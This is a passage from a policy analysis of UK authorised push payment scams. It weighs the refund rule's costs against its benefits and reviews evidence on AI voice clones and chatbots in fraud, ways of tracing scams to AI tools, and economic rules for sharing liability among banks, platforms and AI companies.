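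The number of scams between accounts at the same firm rose about ninefold, but most of the new ones were small, and they remain few compared with the more than 480,000 scam payments made through Faster Payments. Total unauthorised fraud hardly changed, which is evidence against a large shift from tricking customers to stealing their card details. Within that total, however, card fraud rose from £551m to £595m, while remote banking fraud fell from £152m to £104m.

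Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that scammers had changed tactics. One compared fraud to a balloon that bulges somewhere else when you squeeze it. The evaluation also cites Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025), who analysed 1.19 million posts on criminal forums and found that when companies introduced anti-fraud technology, criminals talked more about how to get round it. This evidence makes displacement plausible but doesn't show how much of the growth in international scams comes from displacement.

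The growth in international scams counts against the rule if the rule drove scammers abroad. But if these scams grew because scammers everywhere were becoming more effective, domestic scams would probably have grown too without the rule, and the rule prevented more than £73m.

### Did the savings exceed the costs?

The evaluators compared the fall in losses with what firms spent to achieve it. They excluded refunds because a refund moves a loss from the victim to the banks without reducing it. Total refunds had stayed about the same anyway, since firms refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss.

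Firms' other costs rose by an estimated £44m to £56m a year. About £31m to £42m of this went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting data. The table follows the calculation in Frontier Economics' report and adds a running balance.

| Step | Effect per year | Balance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +£73m | £73m |
| Firms' extra spending | −£44m to −£56m | £17m to £29m |
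| Assumed fall in scams reported after more than six months | +£18m | £35m to £47m |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −£39m | −£4m to £8m |

The first two steps use the best data, although the cost estimate is rough. It comes from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate spending caused by the rule from what they would have spent anyway. This makes the benefits uncertain too, because if a firm would have bought a detection system without the rule, neither its cost nor the fraud it stopped should be attributed to the rule.

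The evaluators got the £18m by assuming that the losses missed by the six-month limit, about a fifth of the total, had fallen as much as the rest. They argued that late-reported scams tend to be larger, so firms have at least as much reason to prevent them. But many victims of investment scams notice too late to claim within the 13-month deadline, so the rule may give firms less reason to prevent long-running scams. Without the £18m, and with all the international growth still counted as a cost, the balance would be between minus £22m and minus £10m.

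Counting the whole £39m against the rule is equally uncertain, and probably too harsh. Without the £18m, the rule still breaks even if it caused no more than about 44% of the growth in international scams, or about 74% using the lower estimate of firms' costs.

The evaluators think the true balance is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule. Their calculation also leaves out effects they could not value in money. They estimate that about 29,600 fewer people a year suffer lasting emotional harm from a scam, but honest customers now face more delays and more frozen accounts. The regulator had forecast that added friction and delays would cost consumers £6m to £25m a year. Deducting that from the £17m to £29m gives a balance of between minus £8m and plus £23m.

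The rule has saved the country as a whole roughly as much money as it has cost. Individual victims gained much more clearly, because they lost less to scammers and recovered more of what they lost. People who support refunds because Ruth should not lose her savings don't need the rule to produce a net gain for the country, but the case for refunds only as a way to reduce fraud is weaker, at least on one year's data.

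### Why the banks' figures show losses rising

UK Finance reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, from £484.0m to £576.4m. Business Quarter reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier. These increases don't necessarily contradict the 21% fall, because they measure something different. UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the case, which can be long after the victim paid.

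Part of the increase in 2025 could well come from scams that the refund rule could not have prevented, because they began before it existed. Suppose a woman starts paying a false investment adviser in January 2024, nine months before the rule, realises the truth in June 2025 and has her case closed in July. UK Finance counts her loss in 2025. Investment scams account for £63m of that year's £92m increase, more than two-thirds.

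The delay does not explain all of the rise, though. Losses from purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025, from £98.7m to £118.1m, and people usually notice quickly when something they bought doesn't arrive. UK Finance accepts that many cases began earlier but says this "alone does not account for the rapid rise".

The evaluators' own cross-check also shows that slow reporting of investment scams cannot be the whole reason why one measure rose and the other fell. When Frontier Economics rearranged its data by the date of the claim, losses were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures without investment scams rose by 21% over the same two years. The evaluators rightly took these similar increases as confirmation that the two sets of data agree.

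Timing may account for much of the remaining difference. The 21% fall is an average for the year to September 2025. The number of scam payments was low for the first several months of that year, then rose again from April. Figures for the second half of 2025 include the later increase but not the earlier low months. Other slow scams, such as romance scams, would add to the gap. If this explanation is right, losses did fall in the rule's first year, but the fall was already shrinking by the end of it.

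Late reporting becomes a weaker explanation with every month. An investment scam that took 18 months to be reported and reached UK Finance's figures in March 2026 would have started around September 2024, just before the rule took effect, so some cases in the 2026 figures are still old ones. But almost all the purchase scams in those figures, and probably most scams of other kinds, must have happened under the rule. Unless investment scams account for nearly all of the 22% increase, some of it is new fraud. Victims may also have become more willing to report scams as they learned about refunds, which would raise recorded losses even if fraud stayed the same.

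A recent rise in losses means that one good year is not evidence of a lasting reduction. It doesn't prove that the rule failed, because losses could have risen further without it. The evaluators could settle much of the dispute by repeating their analysis with payments made up to the end of 2026, once enough time has passed for victims to come forward.

### Cash machines and chip cards

Banks argued over who should pay for fraud long before APP scams. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared how countries handled disputes over cash machine withdrawals in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In the United States, a customer who denied making a withdrawal was entitled to her money back unless the bank could prove her wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was at fault, which she could rarely do because the bank held the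 records.

Anderson argued that American banks suffered less fraud than banks that could blame the customer, even though American customers had less to lose. Being able to blame the customer made those banks careless, and waves of cash-machine fraud followed. American banks did better while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

This supports the idea that liability works best when it falls on the party that can fix the weakness. But the comparison covers a few countries that also differed in their banks, courts and criminals, so it can't show how much liability contributed. The banks also ran the cash machines and issued the cards and codes, whereas Ruth's bank doesn't control the phone call that persuaded her to use its app.

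Chip cards are a more recent example. Chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. To speed up the switch to chips, card networks changed who bore the losses from counterfeit cards, in Britain in 2005 and in the United States in 2015. If a shop could not read chips and accepted a counterfeit of a chip card, the shop or its bank now bore the loss instead of the bank that had issued the card. Shops could avoid this loss by installing a terminal that read chips.

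Counterfeit fraud on British cards fell from £36.9m in 2016 to £12.8m in 2019 and £4.7m in 2025. UK Finance says criminals typically use counterfeit cards in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN, so the fall after 2016 fits the American change, although other countries were adopting chips too. UK Finance credits the technology and doesn't mention liability, but their effects are difficult to separate because the threat of liability was meant to get the technology installed.

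Chip cards didn't end card fraud, because criminals can still use stolen card details online, where nobody checks the chip. Cases of this kind rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but total losses hardly changed, going from £432.3m to £423.5m. Losses from counterfeit cards fell by £32m without an equal rise online, which is a better result than if the fraud had simply moved there. This result also required further security measures, such as one-time passcodes.

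The lesson for APP scams is limited because shops knew exactly what to buy to avoid liability, but no single device would have stopped Ruth's payment. A bank has to keep adjusting its detection models, questioning customers and guessing whether a mother who says she is paying for her daughter's car accident is being scammed.

### What this implies for platforms and AI companies

No study appears to have tested whether charging platforms, phone companies or AI companies reduces fraud. The closest evidence comes from receiving firms, which invested in finding mule accounts once they had to pay. Like a messaging platform, the student's bank had no contract with Ruth. This suggests that a company can respond to liability for people who are not its customers, which weakens the claim that only a victim's own bank has a reason to protect her.

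But a receiving firm's liability is unusually easy to establish. The payment record identifies the account that received the money, so the firm that failed to detect the mule account pays, and it pays less as its checks improve. A platform would have the same incentive only if someone could reliably match each loss to the advert or account behind it. If those matches were often wrong, a careful platform could pay almost as much as a careless one, so platforms would gain little by improving.

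Displacement may also be a bigger problem when liability falls on AI companies. A scammer who avoids British mule accounts still needs an account at some bank, but one who leaves a strict voice-cloning website can switch to an open-weight model, which requires no company's involvement. The same amount of liability would therefore probably prevent less fraud if it fell on the website than on a receiving bank.

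The chip card rule may be a better model for AI companies than the refund rule. It made businesses pay if they lacked a particular safeguard that they could buy. A law could do the same for voice-cloning websites without a working consent check. How much fraud the law prevented would depend on how hard the check was to get past. Chips worked because they were very hard to copy, whereas Consumer Reports' testers got past even a live recording check.

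## How much of the loss AI causes, and whether a scam can be traced to a tool

A card transaction leaves a record of whether the shop's terminal read the chip, which makes it easy to decide who pays. Ruth's call left no such record. To charge the voice-cloning website for her £12,000, somebody would have to show that the scammer used that website and that the cloned voice made a difference. The scam might have worked without it, since criminals were already tricking people by posing as relatives in text messages before cheap voice cloning existed.

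A government deciding whether AI companies should pay for fraud in general has an easier task than a court deciding Ruth's case. The government needs to estimate how much of the total loss would disappear without AI, and experiments and statistics can help it do that even if nobody traces any individual call.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from short recordings. In the first of two tests, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker, and 11% for real clips of two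 people with similar voices.

The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. They mistook about a third of the real voices for AI, which is a problem for any statistic that relies on victims to say whether a scammer used AI.

Newer tests also find that clones often pass as the person they copy. *VIPBench* (2026) collected judgements from 1,290 listeners, who mistook a clone for its source speaker 59% of the time and confused a speaker with a clone of somebody else 27% of the time. The 59% is an average over all judgements, while the 83% is a median listener's score, so the difference doesn't show that clones have become less convincing.

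Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas Ruth has known Amy's for decades. But familiarity may not help as much as one would expect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that participants recognised a clone of a university professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time, even though they knew the professor. Many studies find an accuracy of 60% to 80%. Perhaps people who recognise a voice stop asking whether it is real. However, a parent may know a daughter's voice better than these participants knew the professor's, and one experiment can't settle the matter.

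The script of a scam call doesn't seem to help listeners recognise an AI voice either. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested clips from phone-scam scenarios. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. They tended to treat hesitations and other imperfections as signs of a real person, and a flat delivery as a sign of a machine. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) similarly found that listeners tend to judge clones to be human, even when the clones are made with cheap tools and little source audio.

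The evidence is mixed on whether training helps people detect fake voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes and improved only slightly after hearing examples. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it. At least one other study found an improvement after training sessions.

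These listeners heard recordings, and none of them believed that a relative was in trouble. Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones, so a two-minute call might give Ruth more chance to notice something odd. But a phone line removes some of the detail in a voice, and a frightened mother is less likely to listen for flaws. The tests make it very plausible that Ruth would believe the clone, but they don't measure how many more people pay when a scammer uses a clone than when he puts on a tearful voice and blames a bad line.

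### How persuasive are chatbots?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a chatbot and a person could get someone to comply with a request. It studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional bond with a victim before steering them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one a person and the other a chatbot, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%. Volunteers also trusted the chatbot more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

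These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much difference the tool made. If a scam succeeds more often with a tool than without it, the share of its successes that the tool caused is:

share caused by the tool = (success rate with the tool − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the tool

Here that gives (46 − 18) ÷ 46, or about 61%. If everyone who obeyed the human partner would also have obeyed the chatbot, about six in ten of the people who obeyed the chatbot would have refused the human. A court asking whether the chatbot probably made the difference would want a figure above 50%.

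But 46% of 22 people is about ten, and 18% is about four. If two of the ten had refused the chatbot's request and two more people had agreed to the human's, the estimate would have fallen from 61% to 25%. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who probably persuaded fewer people than an experienced scammer would. They also recommended a different app from the one the chatbot recommended. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can win people's trust over a week, but the 61% illustrates the method and is not an estimate for real scams.

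The formula also depends on what the scammer would have done without the tool. If he would have written to the same victims himself, the chatbot caused only the losses that he wouldn't have caused without it. If he would have been too busy with other victims to write to them, the chatbot caused all of their losses, even if it was no more persuasive than he was.

That second possibility may matter more for organised scams, where conversation takes up most of the labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% made the first contact with victims or built their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that ran without people. Forced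 labour was still cheaper than automation, and senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

AI companies' reports also describe organised use. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered the company's model, Claude, to people running romance scams. OpenAI reported on several scam operations that year, but estimated in October that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. Neither figure measures how much money victims lost. A company that closes a scammer's account can see what the scammer asked the model to write, but usually can't see whether anyone paid.

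### American complaints that mention AI

The $893m that the FBI attributed to AI-related scams in 2025 came from 22,364 complaints, according to PPC Land. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.877bn, so AI-related scams made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. Most of the AI-related losses were from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts those losses at $632m, about 7% of the $8.6bn that Americans reported losing to investment scams of all kinds.

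PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes these as complaints that "contained references to" AI, so the label seems to depend on what the victim wrote, not on a technical examination of the scam. If Ruth lived in America and reported that someone had pretended to be her daughter, her case would probably count only if she added that the voice must have been AI, whether or not she was right.

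The FBI accepts that its figure may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable view of how often criminals use AI, since many victims never notice it, but it is a less safe view of how much loss AI causes. The total appears to include each victim's whole loss, even if AI supplied only a profile picture and the scam would have worked without it. It may also include losses from fake "AI trading" schemes in which the scammers used no AI, because victims might mention AI in their complaints.

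The AI label is rarer outside investment scams, which account for $632m of the $893m in losses that carry it. That leaves $261m for every other kind of crime. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded losses of $929m from romance scams and $797.9m from scammers posing as government officials. Even if the whole $261m came from those two categories, it would be 15% of their combined losses.

### British reports that mention AI

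A similar count by British police is much lower. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud nationally, say victims named AI as a factor in 956 reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2m to £9.6m. The largest group of reports involved investment fraud, often with AI-generated videos of famous people endorsing a scheme. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness of AI, and a new national reporting service replaced the old one during the year.

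City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts reported investment fraud losses at £879.8m for the calendar year. Even if all £9.6m of the AI losses were from investment fraud, they would be about 1% of that total, against 7% in the American figures. The gap probably comes from how victims describe their cases and how the two services sort them, rather than from scammers using AI nearly seven times as much on Americans.

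Both percentages are also far from what the insiders told Gressel and colleagues. If every operation they described uses ChatGPT daily, AI has some part in almost all of those operations' scams, and hardly any victims know it. Claims about "AI's share" of fraud can therefore range from 1% to nearly 100% and still be accurate, depending on whether they count scams where the victim noticed AI or scams where the criminal used it for anything. Neither count measures the losses that would not have happened without AI.

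### Why impersonation fell while other scams grew

British banks' figures don't record AI use, but they show which scams are growing. UK Finance found that impersonation scams fell in 2025, contrary to what the public debate about voice clones would lead one to expect. The table compares 2025 with 2024 and with 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT came out.

| Type of APP scam | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
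|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| CEO scams (posing as a senior manager) | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Investment | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Purchase | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Romance | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | £32.1m | £35.3m | £58.4m |

Losses in both impersonation categories were the lowest since 2020, while losses in the last four types in the table reached record highs. Losses from CEO scams fell by more than half, which is perhaps the most surprising result because an AI clone of a boss ordering an urgent transfer is a standard example of AI fraud. Losses from telephone banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into someone's account by phone, also fell by more than half, to £7.9m. Some victims told police they believed a cloned voice had defeated their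 bank's phone security, but this can't yet be happening on a large scale.

These falls are good evidence that voice clones have not caused impersonation losses large enough to overwhelm the banks' defences, but they don't show that clones are harmless. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings during payment for the fall in bank impersonation, and losses might have fallen further without voice cloning. Scams in which the caller poses as the victim's daughter may also be counted in another category, because UK Finance's description of impersonation mentions only organisations.

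The types of scam that are growing are the ones best suited to chatbots and AI-generated adverts. Romance scam cases rose by 22% in 2025 and losses by 23%, so the average loss hardly changed. We would expect this if chatbots let scammers handle more victims at once without taking more from each. But cases have risen every year since 2020, and the biggest rise, 41%, came in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The bank figures also miss much of this fraud. According to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year*, victims reported losing £102m to romance fraud in 2025, more than two and a half times UK Finance's figure.

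Investment scam losses are also difficult to attribute to AI. They had already reached £171.7m in 2021, then fell to £107.8m in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year of availability, before rising to a record in 2025. Late reporting makes the timing less clear, and the appeal of investments such as crypto changes from year to year. City AM's headline about the 2025 losses cited scammers' use of AI, a plausible explanation that can't be tested with UK Finance's tables.

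The pattern mostly continued in the first half of 2026. Business Quarter reports that investment scams cost £126.3m, 29% more than the £97.7m that Take Five, the banks' anti-fraud campaign, gave for the first half of 2025. Purchase scams cost £66m, and advance-fee losses rose by 73% to £34m. Subtracting these three from the £316m total leaves about £90m for romance, impersonation, CEO and invoice scams together. That is almost exactly half of their total for 2025, so their combined losses were roughly steady.

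Impersonation may have stopped falling, however. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* reports that the bank's customers made 3% fewer impersonation claims in the year to June 2026 but lost 10% more per claim on average, which implies that total losses rose by about 7%. Cases involving false police or bank staff were up 18% in the second quarter. These figures cover only one bank and don't show how many callers used a cloned voice.

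### Tracing a scam to a tool

There are four main ways to connect a scam to the AI that helped produce it. A watermark is a signal, usually inaudible, that a company builds into the sound its model generates. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that shows what made the file and when. An audio detector is software that looks for traces of synthesis in the sound. Company logs are an AI service's records of what its customers upload and request.

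| Method | After a phone call | If nobody recorded the call | If the scammer ran an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | May survive, depending on its design and the line | Nothing to test | He can remove it or choose a model without one |
| Provenance record | Lost, because a call carries the sound and not the file | Nothing to inspect | He has no reason to attach one |
| Audio detector | Less reliable, because the line removes detail | Nothing to test | Can still work, but may not identify the model |
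| Company logs | Unaffected | Still searchable | No company has any |

**Watermarks** are the most promising of these if a recording exists. EU law now requires AI companies to mark synthetic content, so more of it should carry a watermark. The mark has to survive the phone network's compression, and also playback through a loudspeaker if the scammer plays the clone into his phone that way. A mark that survives may still identify only the company that generated the voice. To find the customer, the company would have to put a different mark in each account's audio or search its logs.

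**Provenance records** suit pictures and videos better than calls, so they could not help Ruth, who received only sound. They could help someone who saved a fake celebrity advert, provided the platform had not removed the record when the criminal uploaded the file.

Audio detectors can examine any recording, whether or not the company that made the voice cooperated. Barrington and colleagues note that they mostly work after the event, and that detecting a fake during a live call is still a significant technical challenge. Mistakes also do more harm during live calls, since a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls would interrupt 10,000 in every million. An investigator with one suspicious recording can tolerate that error rate much more easily, but needs more than evidence that the recording is synthetic to charge a particular company.

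Tracing can work well when there is audio to analyse, as it did with the fake Biden recording. The authorities fined the political consultant behind the calls $6m and the phone company that transmitted them $1m, but few family scams will get that much attention.

**Company logs** are therefore the best hope in a case like Ruth's. She knows the call began at ten past two and remembers the car crash, the broken phone and the other driver. If investigators sent those details to the main voice-cloning websites, each could search its logs for a customer who typed matching lines during those two minutes. Amy could also give the websites a sample of her voice to compare with the clones they hold. A match on the time, the words and the voice would be strong evidence, even without a recording.

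This would require the websites to keep their logs long enough, and the law to specify who may search them. Comparing voices would involve many innocent customers' biometric data, so investigators should probably need a court's permission. No website would find a match if the scammer had used his own copy of an open-weight model. If the search failed, Ruth could not tell whether he had used such a model, a website that nobody had asked, or a human actor.

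Written messages are easier to match because Ruth still has them on her phone. If the scammer had used a hosted chatbot, its developer could search for the exact sentences. Without her help, the developer would be less likely to find them. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none, probably because friendly messages look harmless until someone asks for money. In Ruth's case, however, the search would fail because the chatbot ran on the scammer's own computer.

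### What records would settle AI's share

Asking every victim whether the caller used AI would be cheap but misleading. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scam calls use a cloned voice, and that victims judge voices as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did. They would identify 61 of the 100 clones but also mistake 293 of the 900 human callers for AI. Victims would therefore report AI in 35% of calls when the true figure was 10%, and more than four in five of those reports would be wrong.

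Thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases would be better. For each case, investigators would need any recording or messages, the times of contact, and the results of searching AI companies' logs. They could also use seized phones and computers, which would show whether a gang had used open-weight models. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate a share of around 20% to within four percentage points. Estimating the share of losses would take more cases, because a few very large scams account for much of the money.

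Even this would show only how often scammers use AI. To find out how much loss AI causes, researchers would also need to know how often similar scams succeed without it. Seized records could help if a gang had introduced an AI tool partway through a campaign or given it to only some of its workers. Researchers could then put real success rates into the formula above, instead of figures from 22 volunteers and a free app.

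No major reporting service appears to collect all of this. The FBI and the City of London Police count cases in which victims mention AI, but their published figures don't identify the tool or show whether anyone verified its use. UK Finance sorts APP scams by type, payment system and banking channel, but has no category for AI. British banks already use a shared platform to log where each scam began, so they could also log whether the victim has a recording or saved messages. That would cost little, and investigators could see which cases they still had a chance of tracing.

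## How one loss could be divided among several firms

Suppose investigators did trace Ruth's scam, and knew which website had cloned Amy's voice and what each bank's systems had detected. Someone would still have to decide how much of the £12,000 each company should pay. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, usually for accidents or pollution. In much of their work, they warn against simply dividing the loss, because a company that bears only part of it has less reason to prevent it.

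### The cheapest preventer

The best-known test comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If any one of several parties could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on the one who could have done so most cheaply, whether that is a company, a bystander or the victim (Schäfer and Schönenberger 1998). In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi argued that the law should keep down the total cost of accidents, including what people spend on preventing them and on settling who pays.

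The law has to choose for the parties because they can't bargain with each other. Ruth had never heard of the voice-cloning website, and the website would need the same deal with millions of other people. If they could bargain, they could reach the same result without a law. Ruth could pay the website to check consent, if the check cost less than it saved her.

The test's result depends on the type of scam. The buyer may be able to prevent a purchase scam at lower cost than anyone else, but Ruth did not realise she needed to take any precaution.

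The cheapest preventer can be hard to identify. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by the economist Mario Rizzo, calls the concept too elusive for courts when technology keeps changing. Rizzo prefers strict liability, which does not require courts to look for the cheapest preventer. The fraud specialists Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026) are also cautious. Their guide for governments, *Authorised Payment Fraud*, does not judge which measures work, partly because success depends on conditions that vary so much.

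The test also assumes that one party could prevent the loss alone. In a scam, several companies can each prevent part of it, and if only the company that can do so at the lowest cost is liable, the others will tend to spend too little on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point, from Steven Shavell's work on accident law, to the companies that build and supply AI.

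### Four firms with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Each of four firms can buy one precaution, and each precaution stops different scams, so the savings can be added together.

| Firm | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net gain | Share of the loss needed before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm | £0.8m | £1.0m | £0.2m | More than 80% |
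| Receiving firm | £0.6m | £2.0m | £1.4m | More than 30% |
| Platform | £0.5m | £3.0m | £2.5m | More than 17% |
| Voice service | £0.4m | £0.5m | £0.1m | More than 80% |

All four precautions are worth buying. Together they cost £2.3m and prevent losses of £6.5m, a net gain of £4.2m. But a firm that cares only about its own costs will buy a precaution only if its share of the prevented loss exceeds what it spends.

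| Rule | Who acts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, as cheapest preventer, bears everything | Platform | £2.5m |
| The two payment firms pay half each | Receiving firm | £1.4m |
| All four pay a quarter each | Platform | £2.5m |
| Each pays in proportion to the loss it could prevent | Receiving firm and platform | £3.9m |
| A firm that omits its precaution pays for all the loss it would have prevented | All four | £4.2m |

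When the two payment firms each pay half the loss, the sending firm does nothing, because it would have to spend £0.8m to save itself £0.5m. The receiving firm spends £0.6m and saves £1m. Adding the platform and the voice service, with all four firms paying equal shares, raises the total gain. The platform now spends £0.5m to save £0.75m, but the receiving firm drops its precaution because it would save only £0.5m.

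No fixed division of the loss can give all four firms enough reason to act, because the shares they would need to bear add up to more than 200%. A well-chosen division still comes close. If each firm pays in proportion to the loss it could prevent, the platform bears 46% and the receiving firm 31%, and both act. But the receiving firm spends £600,000 to save about £615,000, so a small rise in its costs would remove its reason to act.

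Real precautions overlap more than these do. If the platform removes a false advert, the sending firm has no payment to stop. If this overlap halved the losses prevented by the sending firm's precaution, to £0.5m, the precaution would no longer be worth its £0.8m cost. A regulator who added up each industry's claims about prevented fraud would not notice this.

The case for the voice service's check is just as easily overturned. If scammers switch to other tools and the check prevents only £0.2m of losses, it is no longer worth its £0.4m cost. Compelling all four firms to act would then produce a net gain of £3.9m, compared with £4.1m if the voice service were left out. Liability can correct the mistake of requiring the check if it covers only the loss the check would have prevented, because the service would rather pay £0.2m in compensation than spend £0.4m on the check. More generally,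 Schäfer and Schönenberger write that firms will ignore a standard that is too strict if they pay only for the extra harm their lapse caused. A service that had to pay for every scam using its voices might buy the check anyway.

### Why careless firms may need to pay for more than their share

The same problem appears when firms can choose how much care to take. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's model, a firm goes on adding precautions until:

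cost of the next precaution = the firm's share of the loss × the loss that precaution would prevent

A firm that bears half the loss turns down any precaution that prevents less than £2 of losses for each £1 spent, and at a quarter share the threshold rises to £4.

*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) was the first study of how several wrongdoers respond to liability, and it covered only negligence rules. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) compares negligence with strict liability, using an example of two companies that dump waste in one landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. If the companies always split the clean-up bill by the amount each dumped, each pays for part of the damage from the other's extra loads, so both dump too much.

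If a company pays only when it dumps more than a set limit, but then pays for all the extra damage, neither company gains by exceeding the limit, provided the limit is right. This requires joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. If the careless company owed only its proportionate share, the victim would bear the rest and the company would again take too little care. Kornhauser and Revesz had already concluded in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) that several of the rules courts use to apportion damages are inefficient.

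A rule could also charge every firm for all the damage it added, whether or not it was careless. Kornhauser and Revesz credit this idea to Miceli and Segerson and point out that it collects more than the victim lost. If Ruth's bank and the student's bank could each have stopped her payment on its own, each would owe £12,000. The extra £12,000 would have to go to the state or a prevention fund, since a victim who received it would profit from being scammed.

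### Six ways to pay for a scam

A rule also has to work when a frightened customer reports a loss. The table compares six designs on the points that matter most in practice.

| Design | What the regulator must know | Victim's likely wait | Cost of disputes | If a firm is foreign, insolvent or unidentifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Roughly how much loss each kind of firm can prevent | Days, if one firm pays first and collects from the rest | Low, because conduct is irrelevant | The other firms or the victim must cover its share |
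| Liability for breach of a standard | Which precautions are worth their cost, and who took them | Months or years | High, because every firm defends its conduct | The victim loses that share, unless another firm in breach must cover it |
| Ordered liability | The same, plus a sensible order | Weeks or months | Moderate, because the inquiry can stop at the first breach | The rule must say whether the loss passes to the next firm |
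| Refund first, recourse afterwards | Who qualifies for a refund, and which breaches allow recourse | Days | Moderate to high, but firms bear it | The refunding firm keeps the loss |
| Levy-funded pool | How much each industry should contribute | Days or weeks | Low | The pool pays, though a foreign firm may avoid the levy |
| Compulsory insurance | Who needs cover, and how much | Depends on the liability rule behind it | Can be high if insurers contest claims | The insurer pays for an insolvent firm, but not for an unknown or uninsured one |

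If firms can't tell what a standard of conduct requires, some will take too much care, to be safe, and others too little, hoping to escape liability. Schäfer and Schönenberger expect too much care when the uncertainty is small and too little when it is large. A bank that takes too much care blocks honest payments. Liability under a standard also doesn't depend on how much business a firm does. A voice-cloning website that ran the required check could double its customers without paying for any of the extra scams, whereas under strict liability it would pay for them.

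Ordered liability, which Singapore uses for phishing, can in theory give all four firms in the example a reason to meet their duties. If the first firm has met its duties, the second faces the whole loss unless it has met its own, and so on down the line. But if the first firm is often in breach, those after it rarely pay and have less reason to be careful.

A pool pays victims quickly, but a flat levy costs a firm the same whether it blocks scams or ignores them, so contributions would have to depend on each firm's record. Card networks do something similar. *SoK* (2026), a study of digital currencies in retail payments, describes how card network rules spread the risk of fraud and shift much of the cost to merchants, while people who pay in stablecoins mostly bear fraud losses themselves. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, cite a proposal for stock exchanges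 to pay into a common fund for claims that no single exchange could meet. Jonathan Fisher's proposed levy on British platforms would pay for enforcement and prevention rather than refunds.

Insurance can't replace a liability rule, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Insurance also brings back moral hazard, this time for companies. A fully insured website has little reason to check consent unless the insurer makes it pay part of each claim or charges it more if its checks are poor.

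### Companies that can't pay or can't be found

The scammer owes Ruth everything, but nobody can find him, so every design must specify who pays in his place. One reason for joint liability, according to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, is that it lets one wrongdoer insure another. If the voice-cloning website and the messaging platform had both broken a duty and the website was bankrupt, the platform would pay the full £12,000.

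A milder rule divides an insolvent firm's share among the solvent firms. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an American case in which two solvent parties were 10% and 40% to blame and an insolvent party was responsible for the other 50%. The court kept the ratio between the solvent parties and made them pay 20% and 80% of the loss.

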